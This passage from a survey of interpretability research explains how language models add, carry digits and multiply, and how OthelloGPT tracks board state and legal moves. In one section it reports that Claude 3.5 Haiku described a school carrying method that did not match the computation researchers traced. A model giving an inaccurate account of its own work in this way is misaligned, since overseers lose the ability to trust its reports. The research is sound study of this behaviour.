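Memorising individual questions would not produce this kind of reuse. Naganna and colleagues report something similar in Llama 3 8B, which uses many of the same neurons for symbols, word problems and code. When the model solved a problem in one format but not another, the researchers copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the addition and subtraction errors, although the copied activity may have contained the answer itself.

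### How Haiku explained its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it had got 95. Haiku's explanation was the school method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. But the researchers traced the 95 in this conversation to the same features as before.

They attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but it learned to add through whatever adjustments made its predictions more accurate, so its explanation need not match its computation.

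The explanation is partly right, because Haiku does combine 6 and 9 to get a final 5. The graph shows no separate addition of 3, 5 and a carried 1, though a missing part of the graph could contain one. This is only one sum, but it shows that a model's fluent description of a method is poor evidence that the model used it.

### When a rough size and a last digit are enough

Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart. If an estimate is less than 5 away from the true sum, the true sum is the nearest number with the right last digit. If the error is exactly 5, two numbers tie, and if it is a little larger, the nearest number is wrong by 10. For 36 + 59, where the answer must end in 5, this gives:

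| Estimate | Error | Nearest number ending in 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 92 | 3 | 95 |
| 99 | 4 | 95 |
| 100 | 5 | 95 or 105 |
| 89 | 6 | 85 |
| 103 | 8 | 105 |

Rounding both operands to the nearest ten is not precise enough. For example, 36 + 59 becomes 40 + 60 = 100, which produces a tie between 95 and 105. If fives round up, the method gives the right answer for 69 of the 100 possible pairs of last digits, a tie for 10, and an answer off by 10 for 21. Rounding to the nearest multiple of 5 always works, because each operand is off by at most 2 and the sum by at most 4.

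The size path must use some information about the last digits. The tens in 36 and 59 add up to 80, so adding a final 5 without the carry would give 85. An estimate near 92 accounts for the carry, because the closest number ending in 5 is 95.

The limit stays at 5 however large the numbers are. For a sum of 95, that allows an error of about 5%, but for a sum of 7,595 it allows less than 0.07%. If a model's estimates can be off by as much as 1%, this method is reliable only for sums below 500.

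The more digits are known exactly, the less accurate the estimate needs to be. If the last two digits are certain, the candidates are 100 apart and the estimate can be off by up to 49, but it must still distinguish 95 from 195. Llama made this kind of error in the months experiment when it output 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that Llama may not represent the hundreds at all when counting months, because those sums are always small.

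### Separate digits in Llama and Mistral

Some models make errors that a size estimate and a last digit do not fully explain. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested Llama 3 8B on 5,000 sums of seven numbers, with totals below 1,000. Most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. For sums of four to eight numbers, about 80% of wrong answers had only one wrong digit, often not the last.

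The two-path method produces an error of 10 when the estimate is slightly too far off. But an error such as 633 for 833 looks more like a mistake in one digit than a bad estimate, because an estimate that is off by 200 should not have the right tens digit.

The two researchers found another sign of this when they asked Llama which of two numbers was larger. The numbers differed in only one digit, as in 121 and 171. Llama was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97% when the tens digit did and 92% when the hundreds digit did. If it compared overall sizes, it should have done best on the pairs with different hundreds digits.

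Levy and Geva then trained probes on 1,800 numbers to read each digit as a position on a circle, and tested them on 200 others. In base 10, the probes read every digit correctly for 91% of numbers in Llama and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Accuracy was below 20% in most other bases, and below 1% for probes that used a single circle for the whole number. The result is more surprising for Llama, because Mistral already processes numbers one digit at a time.

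To test whether Llama uses these circles, researchers gave it prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and moved one digit halfway round its circle. Moving the tens digit should change 7 to 2 and the answer to 325. Llama gave exactly the intended number in 10–15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar change along a straight line succeeded less than 1% of the time. The circles therefore affect Llama's answers, but it probably also has other information about the number.

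### Circuits for each digit

These experiments concern how models store numbers. *Modular Arithmetic* presents evidence that they also add digit by digit. In three models, the researchers gave one column's group of neurons its activity from another sum, using 200 pairs of sums in which no column carries. The table gives the share of swaps that changed the answer to exactly the predicted number:

| Model | Units | Tens | Hundreds |
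|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 51% | 33% | 68.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 15% | 33.5% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 44% | 54% | 51.5% |

In the larger Llama, the swaps lowered the probability of the original answer by 29–41 percentage points, compared with 57–79 in the smaller one. The columns could be less separate in the larger model, or neurons outside the chosen groups could have preserved the original answer.

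The separation is also imperfect in the 8B model. Swapping the units neurons added 31 points to the probability of the intended answer, but it also added 11 points to the probability of an answer with both the units and tens digits changed.

Gemma 2 9B outputs one digit at a time, and its neurons are grouped differently. When it is about to produce the first digit of a three-digit answer, the hundreds group includes 70–90% of the neurons in each late layer. Only a few layers have a tens group, and none has a units group. This makes sense because the model has to compute only the hundreds digit at that point, and perhaps a carry from the tens.

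Digit circuits and a size path could partly overlap. For two-digit sums, a neuron that responds to results in the nineties detects the tens digit and also roughly measures size. The two functions differ at boundaries such as 89 and 90, which are almost equal in size but have different tens digits. Haiku seems to have both kinds of feature. Its feature for sums near 92 depends on size, and Ameisen and colleagues also found features for numbers that begin with 9 or 95.

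### The order across layers

If a model works in stages, different kinds of information should become readable at different depths. Yan tested this in Llama 3 8B Instruct by training a linear probe at each of its 32 layers, at the last token of the prompt. The model got 97% of additions of one- to six-digit numbers right.

| Information | When it becomes readable |
|---|---|
| Whether the problem has the form a + b, b + a or a + a, with a larger than b | Near 100% by layer 14, on four-digit numbers with a probe trained on two-digit ones |
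| Whether a column carries | Rises from about layer 14, near 100% by layer 19 |
| The sum, within a range of ten numbers | Rises sharply around layer 16, near 100% from layer 19 |
| Each digit of the sum | High and stable after about layer 28 |
| The answer as the top-ranked token | First happens between layers 23 and 31, most often at layer 30 |

Yan interprets this to mean that the model first recognises the problem, then computes the sum, represents its digits and prepares the output. The early layers do seem to process the form of the problem before the sum is available. The answer token also appears late, which fits the results from Haiku, where almost no feature represents the full answer until the last layers.

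The middle of the sequence is less certain. Each probe for the sum covered a narrow range such as 500 to 509, where the numbers differ only in their last digit, so the probes' success at layer 19 does not show that Llama already had the whole sum. The later probes had the harder task of reading a digit across many sums, so they could reach high accuracy later even if the digits were present all along. None of these probes compares a rough size with an exact last digit, so they cannot show whether Llama works out the two in parallel.

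### A general method within a range

Haiku's last-digit path is a general method because it needs only the 100 possible pairs of digits to find the last digit of a sum of whole numbers of any length. Ameisen and colleagues found that the connections follow this rule beyond 36 + 59, since the features for sums ending in 5 receive input from several pairs of digits that add up to a number ending in 5.

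The size path is general only within a range of operands. If its error is always below 5 for two-digit operands, the two paths together form an algorithm for those sums, even though the size path is approximate. The graph for a single sum is not enough to establish that the error always stays below 5. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe such graphs as records of one calculation rather than general algorithms for x + y.

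Replacement features may also break up a geometric structure. If a model added with a number helix, for example, the graph would still show a long list of lookup-table features. Some of the apparent heuristics in Haiku may therefore be artifacts of the method.

Ameisen and colleagues prefer to call their finding a "Graph of Heuristics". Rough facts about the operands lead to facts about the sum, which combine into more exact facts. This is more structured than a bag of heuristics, whose parts contribute independently, but it doesn't remove the limit on the size of the numbers. To reach 7,595 in the same way, a model would need a far more precise estimate or exact values for the tens and hundreds, and those exact values depend on carries.

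## Carrying with a one-digit lookahead

Carries are awkward for a language model because it writes a number from left to right, while carries move from right to left. The model has to choose the first digit before writing the others, so it must work out in advance whether a carry will reach that digit. For example, 123,456 + 876,543 is 999,999, but 123,456 + 876,544 is 1,000,000.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that models do this with a heuristic that takes only the next column into account. Unlike most proposed heuristics, this one is precise enough to predict how often a model will fail and on which sums. The researchers tested it on Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Llama 3 8B, using numbers from 100 to 899.

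### What the probes could read

Mistral and Gemma write numbers one digit at a time. The researchers trained linear probes to read each digit of a sum's answer from the model's internal state just before it wrote the first digit. They used 4,500 sums for training and 500 others for testing. The probes read the first digit with high accuracy, and they read the tens digit notably better than the units digit. Accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24% in every layer, compared with about 10% for guessing. In Llama, which produces all three digits as a single token, the probes could read all of them.

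Baeumel and colleagues concluded that Mistral and Gemma make little use of the units column when they generate the hundreds digit. But a probe for the units digit of the sum does not directly test this, because a model could represent the carry without representing that digit. For example, 1 + 1 and 7 + 5 both end in 2, but only 7 + 5 carries.

### The rule

Let t be the sum of the digits in the next column to the right, and m the largest carry that could enter that column. With k operands, m is 9k/10 rounded down, so it is 1 for two operands and 3 for four. The rule picks one of two carries at random, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down:

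carry = ⌊t/10⌋ or ⌊(t + m)/10⌋

If both expressions give the same number, the rule is certain to be right. Otherwise it has a 50% chance.

- **147 + 293.** The tens digits add up to 13. With or without a carry from the units, the tens column passes on 1, so the first digit is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The answer is 440, so the rule succeeds.
- **147 + 255.** The tens digits add up to 9. The column passes on 0 if nothing arrives from the units and 1 if a carry does. The rule picks 3 or 4 by a coin toss, and the right answer is 402.
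- **186 + 261 + 198 + 256.** The tens digits add up to 28, and the units can add anything from 0 to 3. The carry is therefore 2 or 3, and the first digit 8 or 9. The right answer is 901, which the rule again gets half the time.

### A match that depends on the weighting

The tens digits of two operands can add up to any of 19 numbers, from 0 to 18, and only a sum of 9 leaves the carry to a 50/50 guess. Baeumel and colleagues therefore calculated an expected first-digit accuracy of (18 + 0.5)/19, or 97.4%. Gemma got 97.1% of first digits right with no solved example in the prompt and 98.0% with one. Mistral got 94.6% without an example and 97.5% with one. The researchers describe the prediction as almost exactly right.

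However, the calculation gives all 19 sums equal weight, although they are not equally common. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, ten add up to 9 and one adds up to 0. With random digits, the rule makes a 50/50 guess 10% of the time, so its expected accuracy is 95%.

Three of the four observed figures are clearly above that. Chance variation can't explain the difference, because each figure is based on 5,000 sums and should vary by only about 0.3 points. Improving the rule would not raise its accuracy much. The units column carries slightly less than half the time, so when the tens digits add up to 9, the best guess is no carry. A rule that always guessed this would be right about 96% of the time overall in this dataset, where every sum is below 1,000. Gemma therefore does better than any rule that uses only the tens column could.

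The recalculation is simple for more operands too. The last digit of a column's sum is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, and with k operands, k − 1 of those leave the carry open. For up to ten operands, the expected accuracy is therefore 1 − (k − 1)/20. For four operands this gives 85%, compared with the published 87.8%. (Sums of several operands often have four digits, and the next column is then the hundreds, whose digits run only from 1 to 8. This changes the four-operand figure by about a tenth of a point.)

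The table compares both predictions with the accuracy of the two models on the first digit when the prompt contained no solved example:

| Operands | Published prediction | With random digits | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.4% | 95% | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| 3 | 92.8% | 90% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| 4 | 87.8% | 85% | 83.4% | 79.2% |
| 5 | 82.6% | 80% | 80.4% | 72.3% |
| 6 | 77.3% | 75% | 66.1% | 64.3% |
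| 8 | 66.4% | 65% | 15.8% | 43.6% |
| 11 | 54.0% | 55% | 12.2% | 5.4% |

For three to five operands, the corrected figures fit somewhat better than the published ones. With more operands, both models did far worse than either set of figures predicts. They did better with one solved example in the prompt, and Baeumel and colleagues consider the rule a good predictor in that setting. Even then, the models fell somewhat short of it with eight or more operands, and the researchers suspect that they saw few such long sums in training. The first digit is also the easiest part of the task. With six operands and no example, Gemma got only 2% of complete answers right.

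### The coin toss does most of the damage

The predicted decline comes mainly from the coin toss, not the short lookahead. Suppose four operands have tens digits that add up to 27. The tens column carries 3 instead of 2 only if it receives a carry of 3 from the units, which requires the units digits to add up to at least 30. That happens about 2% of the time, but the rule gives 3 half the time.

A model that used only the next column but always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of first digits right with four operands and about 93% with ten. A one-digit lookahead alone therefore does not imply a fall in accuracy towards 50%. Gemma's and Mistral's accuracy falls much faster than this, so something else must also go wrong with more operands. The models may choose the less likely carry or add up the columns inaccurately.

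### Five kinds of carry

Average accuracy on random sums is a weak test because many rules could give about 97%. Baeumel and colleagues also built five sets of 100 two-operand sums, each with a different carry pattern. The table gives each model's accuracy on the first digit.

| Carry pattern | Example | Rule's prediction | Mistral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 = 355 | Right | 100% | 100% |
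| Units carry, tens do not | 236 + 125 = 361 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| Tens carry directly | 252 + 163 = 415 | Right | 100% | 99% |
| A carry from the units makes the tens carry | 246 + 155 = 401 | Coin toss | 77% | 81% |
| Tens digits add up to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 = 398 | Coin toss | 71% | 86% |

This is the best evidence for the heuristic. Nearly all the errors are in the two sets where the heuristic should cause them. The last set is especially informative because its sums, such as 256 + 142, have no carries and should be easy if carrying were the difficulty. Llama, which doesn't have to write the first digit separately, got at least 99% in every set.

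The same results show that the rule is incomplete. When the tens digits add up to 9, a model that uses only the tens column has to guess whether a carry arrives from the units column. The fraction of cases in which it guesses a carry is its accuracy when one arrives, and the remaining fraction is its accuracy when none does, so the two accuracies add up to 100% however it guesses. For Mistral they add up to 148% and for Gemma to 167%. Both models evidently use some information about the units column before they write the first digit, even though the probes could hardly read the units digit.

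One possible source is a rough estimate of size, like the one researchers found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For 246 + 155, an estimate slightly above 400 would often be enough to choose a 4 as the first digit. A later version of the paper by Baeumel and colleagues describes mistakes that fit this idea, because the model stayed close to the true sum even after getting the first digit wrong. When it began the answer to 246 + 155 with a 3, it tended to write 391 instead of 301, which has the correct last two digits. When it began the answer to 256 + 142 with a 4, it tended to write 400 instead of 498, which again has the correct last two digits.

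### Six-digit numbers in Llama

Llama writes a six-digit answer as two tokens of three digits each. If it uses a one-digit lookahead, its first token should reflect a carry from the hundreds but miss one that starts further right. Baeumel and colleagues tested this with three more sets of 100 sums. Llama did well when nothing carried and when the hundreds carried directly, as in 111,721 + 111,435. Its accuracy on the thousands digit dropped sharply when a carry from the tens made the hundreds carry, as in 111,382 + 111,634 = 223,016.

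This is good evidence that the difficulty arises at the boundary between tokens. Llama handles such carries without trouble inside a token, and Yan could read the carry in every column. But the six-digit test lacked a set in which the hundreds digits add up to 9 and no carry arrives, so the drop could also come from a different heuristic, in which the model treats every sum of 9 as having no carry instead of choosing at random.

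### What the rule foresaw

The order of the paper's results affects how much they show. The paper first measured how accuracy declined from two to eleven operands. It then ran the probes, proposed the rule based on what they could and couldn't decode, and showed that the rule gives a similar decline. The rule therefore explains a result that was already known, and the explanation is loose because it depends on the coin toss.

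The five carry sets and the six-digit test are closer to real predictions, because the rule specifies which sums should be hard and the researchers built sets of sums to check it. Gemma would have scored about 97% on an ordinary test of random two-operand sums, and that score would not have shown that the errors were concentrated in a tenth of the problems. Someone who knew the rule could have identified 256 + 142 as risky in advance, but they would have overestimated the risk, since the models got most of these sums right.

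The first version of the paper, from February 2025, includes no circuit interventions, so its account of the mechanism depends on probes and error patterns. In the later version, Baeumel and colleagues identified a circuit that brings in information about a direct carry from the next column and confirmed its role by intervening on it. This supports the claim that models look one column ahead but doesn't rule out that they look further, since other components could bring in information from other columns.

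In the later version, published in November 2025, Baeumel and colleagues also make a stronger claim about accuracy, calling the heuristic an upper bound on performance. But Gemma 2 9B, one of the models they added, got 98.8% of first digits right without an example and 99.2% with one. Both figures are above the published 97.4% and the corrected 95%. Gemma 2 2B stayed below the corrected figure, at 92.2% and 94.6%. The larger model may have learned to look further ahead, or to make better use of approximate size.

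Other work on circuits also suggests a mechanism more flexible than a fixed window. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, report that a few attention heads in the middle layers control carrying, and that each handles carries of a different length. According to them, models fail on long sums because none of these heads attends to the whole sequence. In some tests, *Modular Arithmetic* swaps the units neurons so that the new units digits would produce a carry. In one example, the answer should become 572 if the swap affects only the units digit, or 582 if it also passes on a carry. The paper concludes that the model probably handles carries by separate mechanisms.

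### Noise near a carry boundary

Wen, Zhu and colleagues explain carry errors without a fixed window in *The Shape of Addition* (2026). They studied how Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba that writes one digit at a time, adds three ten-digit numbers. In their account, the model estimates a continuous quantity, the carry potential, and rounds it down to get the carry. It makes a mistake when noise pushes the estimate across a whole number.

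The carry potential Φ of a column is the total of everything to its right, measured in units of that column. If r₁ is the sum of the digits one column to the right, r₂ the sum two columns to the right and so on, then

Φ = r₁/10 + r₂/100 + r₃/1000 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11, so the potential for the hundreds digit is Φ = 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the correct carry of 1. An estimate of 1.45 or 1.6 would give the same carry, but when the potential is close to a whole number, such as 1.02 or 0.98, a small error can change the carry.

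Wen and colleagues assume that the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If d is the part of Φ after the decimal point, then

chance of error = Q(d/σ) + Q((1 − d)/σ)

where Q(x) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds its average by more than x standard deviations. The first term is the risk of missing a carry and the second is the risk of adding one too many. The error rate should be high near whole numbers and close to zero halfway between them.

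The researchers found this pattern in 10,000 sums. The best fit had σ = 0.05 and explained 80% of the variation in the rate of off-by-one errors (R² = 0.80). At the fifth digit of the answer, 93% of the errors were off by exactly one, as a missed or extra carry would produce. Qwen3-8B and Gemma 3 4B showed similar curves, with a somewhat looser fit. The first and last digits of the answer did not follow the curve, and Baeumel and colleagues did most of their testing on the first digit.

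### Where the two accounts disagree

The one-digit rule and the noisy carry model both predict errors on sums like 147 + 255, but they differ on others. The table compares their predictions for the first digit of two-operand sums. It uses σ = 0.05 for illustration, a value taken from a different task and model.

| Sum | Tens digits add up to | Carry potential | Chance of error, one-digit rule | Chance of error, noisy carry |
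|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 + 293 | 13 | 1.40 | 0% | 0% |
| 147 + 255 | 9 | 1.02 | 50% | 34% |
| 141 + 250 | 9 | 0.91 | 50% | 4% |
| 151 + 250 | 10 | 1.01 | 0% | 42% |

A test on the last two rows would distinguish the accounts, but neither paper reports one. The noisy model has an advantage on the existing data because it allows the units column to influence the first digit, which the results of Mistral and Gemma on the five carry sets require.

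On three-operand sums, random noise and a one-digit lookahead are hard to tell apart. The digits beyond the next column together contribute between 0 and 0.3 to the carry potential, with a standard deviation of 0.05 when the digits are random. A model that ignored those digits and assumed an average contribution would therefore make errors of the same typical size as the noise fitted to Qwen3-4B. That apparent noise could come from a one-digit lookahead. Researchers could test this by keeping the next column fixed, varying the digits beyond it, and checking whether the errors depend on those digits or occur at random.

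With more operands, lookahead alone is no longer a sufficient explanation. The fitted noise rises to 0.12 for four operands and 0.25 for five, while the contribution of the ignored digits varies by only about 0.06 in both cases. Wen and colleagues suggest that attention becomes diluted as it gathers more numbers. They do not derive the increase from their model, so the noise for six or seven operands would also have to be measured.

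### Does the noise sit in the carry?

Two further experiments support the idea that the carry is the weak point. In the first, the researchers used one probe to read the sum of a column's own digits from the final layer and another to read the carry potential, then calculated the answer digit from both. They replaced the model's digit with the calculated digit whenever the two differed, and 86.7% of the resulting digits were correct. Using the true carry instead of the probe's raised this to 96.0%, while using the true column sum raised it to only 90.5%, so the information about the carry was less accurate than the information about the column.

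The second experiment shifted the model's final internal state along the line from a typical "digit 4, carry 1" state to a typical "digit 5, carry 2" state. The paper reports results for four sums. A correct 4 with a potential of 1.62 needed a push of 0.5 to become a 5, while a wrong 4 with a potential of 2.00 needed only 0.3. In the other direction, a correct 5 at 2.36 needed a push of 0.5, and a wrong 5 at 1.96 needed only 0.1. The wrong digits were closer to the boundary, as predicted.

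But this intervention was made right before the output, where moving a state towards typical 5s should make a 5 more likely whatever the mechanism, so it provides little evidence about how the model computed the carry. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't found the circuit, though their layer-by-layer probes suggest that attention writes most of the carry information and the MLPs then refine it.

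The pattern may also depend on how thoroughly a model has learned to add. A small transformer trained only on addition showed the same rise in errors near whole numbers before its training had finished. After training finished, its internal states for different digits formed more isolated clusters. Wen and colleagues take this as a sign that more complete training sharpens the rounding step, so noisy carrying need not be a permanent limit of transformers.

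### Long sums in larger models

Carry errors also occur in much larger models. Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, asked leading models of 2025 to add two numbers of up to 100 digits and write only the answer. They called an error a "close carry" when the first wrong digit was one too high and the column to its right totalled 9, or when the digit was one too low and that column totalled 10. These totals include any carry into the column.

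Close carries accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 more often misaligned the numbers, as if one had been shifted sideways before the addition. Together, these two kinds of error accounted for 87.9% of Claude's mistakes, 92.4% of Gemini's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. Misalignment is unrelated to lookahead and seems to depend partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5, which processes digits in groups of three, did better when the numbers' length was a multiple of three.

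Bie and colleagues also checked whether close carries fail independently. If each one fails independently with probability p, a model should get a sum with n of them right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 2% and 15 close carries, that is 74%. They selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and counted how many of those carries each model got right before its first carry error. The counts were often near the prediction, although several models made fewer errors at the last close carry than independence would imply.

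Independent failures fit the noisy carry model well, since each digit involves a new estimate. They also explain why accuracy on short sums poorly predicts accuracy on long ones. A model that fails on 2% of close carries looks nearly perfect on three-digit numbers. However, the counts cannot distinguish noise from a one-digit lookahead, because a close carry can arise in several ways. The one-digit rule predicts errors when a total of 10 comes from digits that add up to 9 plus a carry, but not when the digits add up to 10 by themselves.

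Such errors matter less when a model can run code. Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution usually calculated the sum with a short program, and its few errors came from not using the program or from miscopying the result.

### Multiplication errors follow another pattern

Long multiplication also involves carries, and *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested whether the noisy carry model works there, using 16,991 multiplications and five small open models. For products of two-digit numbers in Qwen3.5-2B, the best-fitting curve had an R² of −1.74, which means it predicted the error rates worse than a flat line at their average would.

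Carries can be larger in multiplication than in addition. When a model adds three numbers, the carry is at most 2, but in 99 × 99 the tens column produces a carry of 17. The model also has to compute several partial products before it can add them, and an error in any of these can change the result. Sums with more carries were still harder, so carrying contributes to the difficulty.

Bolton and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen3.5-2B's errors. Of the 3,542 tens digits it got wrong, 92.7% had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct digit. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would give 44.4%. A missed or extra carry of 1 always changes the parity, so it can't explain these same-parity errors. In the highest columns of the longest products, by contrast, 64% and 85% of the errors were off by one.

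The researchers suggest that the model tracks a digit's parity more reliably than the digit itself. That would fit the evidence that language models encode numbers partly as waves with a period of 2, but the researchers examined only the model's answers, not its internal state. The effect was much weaker in the other two Qwen models, at 69.5% and 67.9%, and absent in Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 4 E2B. The last two got fewer than 30% of the products right, so their errors may be too close to guesswork to show a pattern. Accuracy doesn't fully explain these differences, because Qwen3.5-0.8B got more products right than Qwen3.5-2B but kept the right parity less often.

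## Local rules in an Othello model, and when rules amount to an algorithm

The best-known board-game example in the debate over heuristics and algorithms is OthelloGPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in Othello. In a 2024 interim report, four researchers argued that it had learned a bag of heuristics. Some readers replied that an algorithm inside a transformer may simply look like a long list of local rules.

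In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if the new disc and another disc of the same colour enclose a straight line of opposing discs, horizontally, vertically or diagonally. The enclosed discs then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, and the disc on a given square may flip many times during a game.

Kenneth Li and co-workers trained OthelloGPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet only about one in 10,000 of its top predictions is illegal. Probes can read from its internal state whether each square is empty, "mine" (held by the player about to move) or "theirs", and editing this information changes the predicted moves to match. The model therefore seems to reconstruct the board from the list of moves and then use the board to find legal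 next moves. The four researchers wanted to know how it does both steps.

### A rule for one square

In the notation used for OthelloGPT, A4 is on the top edge of the board, with B4, C4 and D4 in a line below it. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study from the same project, traces the following rule:

If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs".

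"Theirs" is from the next player's point of view, so the rule assigns these discs to the player who has just moved. This is a reasonable guess, because a legal move on A4 must enclose discs in at least one of five directions, one of which runs down this column. But the move may have flipped discs in another direction without changing this column.

Neuron 421 in layer 1 adds the "theirs" marks to the residual stream. A neuron in layer 0 activates when a player plays A4, which pushes neuron 421 to activate. Neuron 377, also in layer 0, suppresses neuron 421 if B4 is empty. If B4 was played earlier, three attention heads carry a signal from that move that switches neuron 377 off. The case study did not trace the check on C4.

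The study examined the move on A4 in 50 games:

| State of B4 and C4 after the move | Games | Neuron 421 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "theirs" | 37 | Active, correctly |
| At least one empty | 6 | Inactive |
| Both occupied, at least one "mine" | 7 | Active, wrongly |

The neuron was therefore right about both squares in 37 of the 44 games in which it was active. Later layers corrected the seven mistakes. In one game, the probe read C4 as "theirs" after layer 1, gave no clear reading after layer 2 and correctly read "mine" after layer 3. The reading was correct by layer 3 or 4 in six of the seven games, and by layer 1 in the other.

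The rule is also only one of several influences on these squares. In the game where the study began, it accounted for 20–25% of the change that settled C4 as "theirs", and two other neurons that respond to the same column contributed too. The researchers suspect that OthelloGPT builds the whole board from many such rules. Their evidence is that the readings for many squares rise and fall repeatedly in the first five layers, as they would if the rules partly contradicted each other.

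### Patterns that make a move legal

For the second step, the researchers listed 1,036 board patterns. Each consists of a square to play on, a line of opposing discs next to it, and one of the player's discs at the far end. They then looked for neurons that are active when the board contains at least one of a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. They scored each neuron by its F1, which is 1 if the neuron is active on exactly the boards that contain one of those patterns and falls with false alarms and misses.

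Across 60,000 boards, 610 neurons had an F1 above 0.99. Those in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns, and including every neuron with an F1 above 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%.

These figures probably understate the coverage. The board has 1,036 straight lines of three or more squares, counting each direction separately. But 76 of them start on one of the four centre squares, where nobody can play because those squares hold discs from the beginning of the game. If the percentages are out of 1,036, the neurons cover about 81% and 98% of the 960 lines that start on a playable square.

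Ablating one of these neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of 1.5% and raised that of other moves by 0.03%. In layer 7, the last layer, ablation raised the probability of the move by 15%, so the neurons there suppress legal moves. The researchers think this is because the training games were random, so training rewards a model for giving every legal move the same probability. Without suppression, a move that is legal in three directions might score higher than one legal in only one.

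Other parts of the model use cruder rules. Some neurons respond to the number of moves played so far, regardless of which moves they were. This helps because corners are never legal in the first few moves and are more likely to be legal later. Middle layers also tend to score illegal squares next to a disc above other illegal squares, although a neighbouring disc is not enough to make a move legal.

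The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT uses only a bag of independent heuristics, but they could not rule out that it had also learned a succinct algorithm.

### Two follow-up tests

Two of the four researchers later tested the idea on a larger scale with Singh, Wen and colleagues in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025). They tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the board. Trees with at most four tests in a row predicted activity well (R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5.

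They then chose two patterns that make the same square legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row, and set the neurons for one pattern to zero. For the 48 squares outside the central 4 × 4 block, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of positions with that pattern, but in only 8% of positions with the other. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to particular patterns. But in most positions with the first pattern, the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, which suggests the model has other ways to recognise legal moves.

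The remaining neurons in layer 5 may be just as rule-like. A tree with four questions can't fully check a pattern of five or more squares, and over 40% of the patterns are that long. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that some computations may be spread over groups of neurons.

*Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model* (Maar, 2025) tested the first step, in which the model computes which discs to flip. Each rule specified a disc at the end of a line, a direction, and the number of discs to flip. Maar matched neurons to these rules, then ran the model with every neuron fixed at its average activity except those whose rules applied to the current move. If the matched neurons compute the flips, the model should still flip the right discs.

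It did no better than with all the neurons ablated, except in later layers, where the experiment left many neurons intact. Maar describes this as possible mild evidence against the claim that individual neurons follow interpretable rules. The caution seems right, because the experiment tested only one set of rules, matched neurons to them loosely, and might have contained a bug. In two cases that Maar checked by hand, a single neuron did cause the flip.

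Maar also found a more general mechanism in the attention layers. Most heads attend either to the current player's earlier moves or to the opponent's, and they copy the owner of each square from those positions. Recent moves and moves that flipped the square count for more. This description correctly predicted 82% of what the attention layers contributed about the ownership of occupied squares. Different heads cover different regions of the board but use the same method.

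### Parallel algorithms can look like lists of rules

The main objection to the 2024 report is that finding local checks in a network does not show that there is no algorithm. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and does much of its work in parallel, so any algorithm it runs this way will consist of many local checks.

One reader illustrated this with a textbook circuit for adding binary numbers, which contain only 0s and 1s. A column produces a carry if both of its digits are 1, and it passes on a carry from the right if at least one of them is 1. Numbering the columns from the right, column 3 therefore sends out a carry if at least one of these statements is true:

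- Column 3 contains two 1s.
- Column 2 contains two 1s, and column 3 contains at least one.
- Column 1 contains two 1s, and columns 2 and 3 each contain at least one.

For 011 + 101 (3 + 5 in decimal), only the third statement is true. It produces the leading 1 in the answer, 1000, which is 8.

The checks don't depend on each other, so for two numbers with 64 binary digits, 2,080 checks can run at the same time to find every carry. A few more steps complete the sum. The number of steps stays the same for longer numbers if each unit can take any number of inputs. Computer scientists call this a constant-depth circuit.

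Each check looks like a heuristic on its own, as the neurons in the modular-addition networks did, but the circuit counts as an algorithm because a short description generates all of its checks. Computer scientists need this idea because a circuit takes inputs of only one size, so adding numbers of any length requires a separate circuit for each length. If these circuits could be completely unrelated, they could have the answers built in. For example, the nth circuit could output whether the nth computer program ever stops, although no algorithm can answer that question in general. Computer scientists exclude such cases by requiring the family of circuits to be *uniform*, which means that a single program takes the input size and writes out the right circuit. For the adder, the program only needs to list each carry's possible starting columns and the columns it must pass through.

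However, OthelloGPT's rule for A4 is sometimes wrong, whereas every check in the adder is exact. An algorithm can start with rough guesses if its later steps always correct them. Researchers have seen OthelloGPT make such corrections in particular games but have not identified a procedure that guarantees them.

### Looking for a short description

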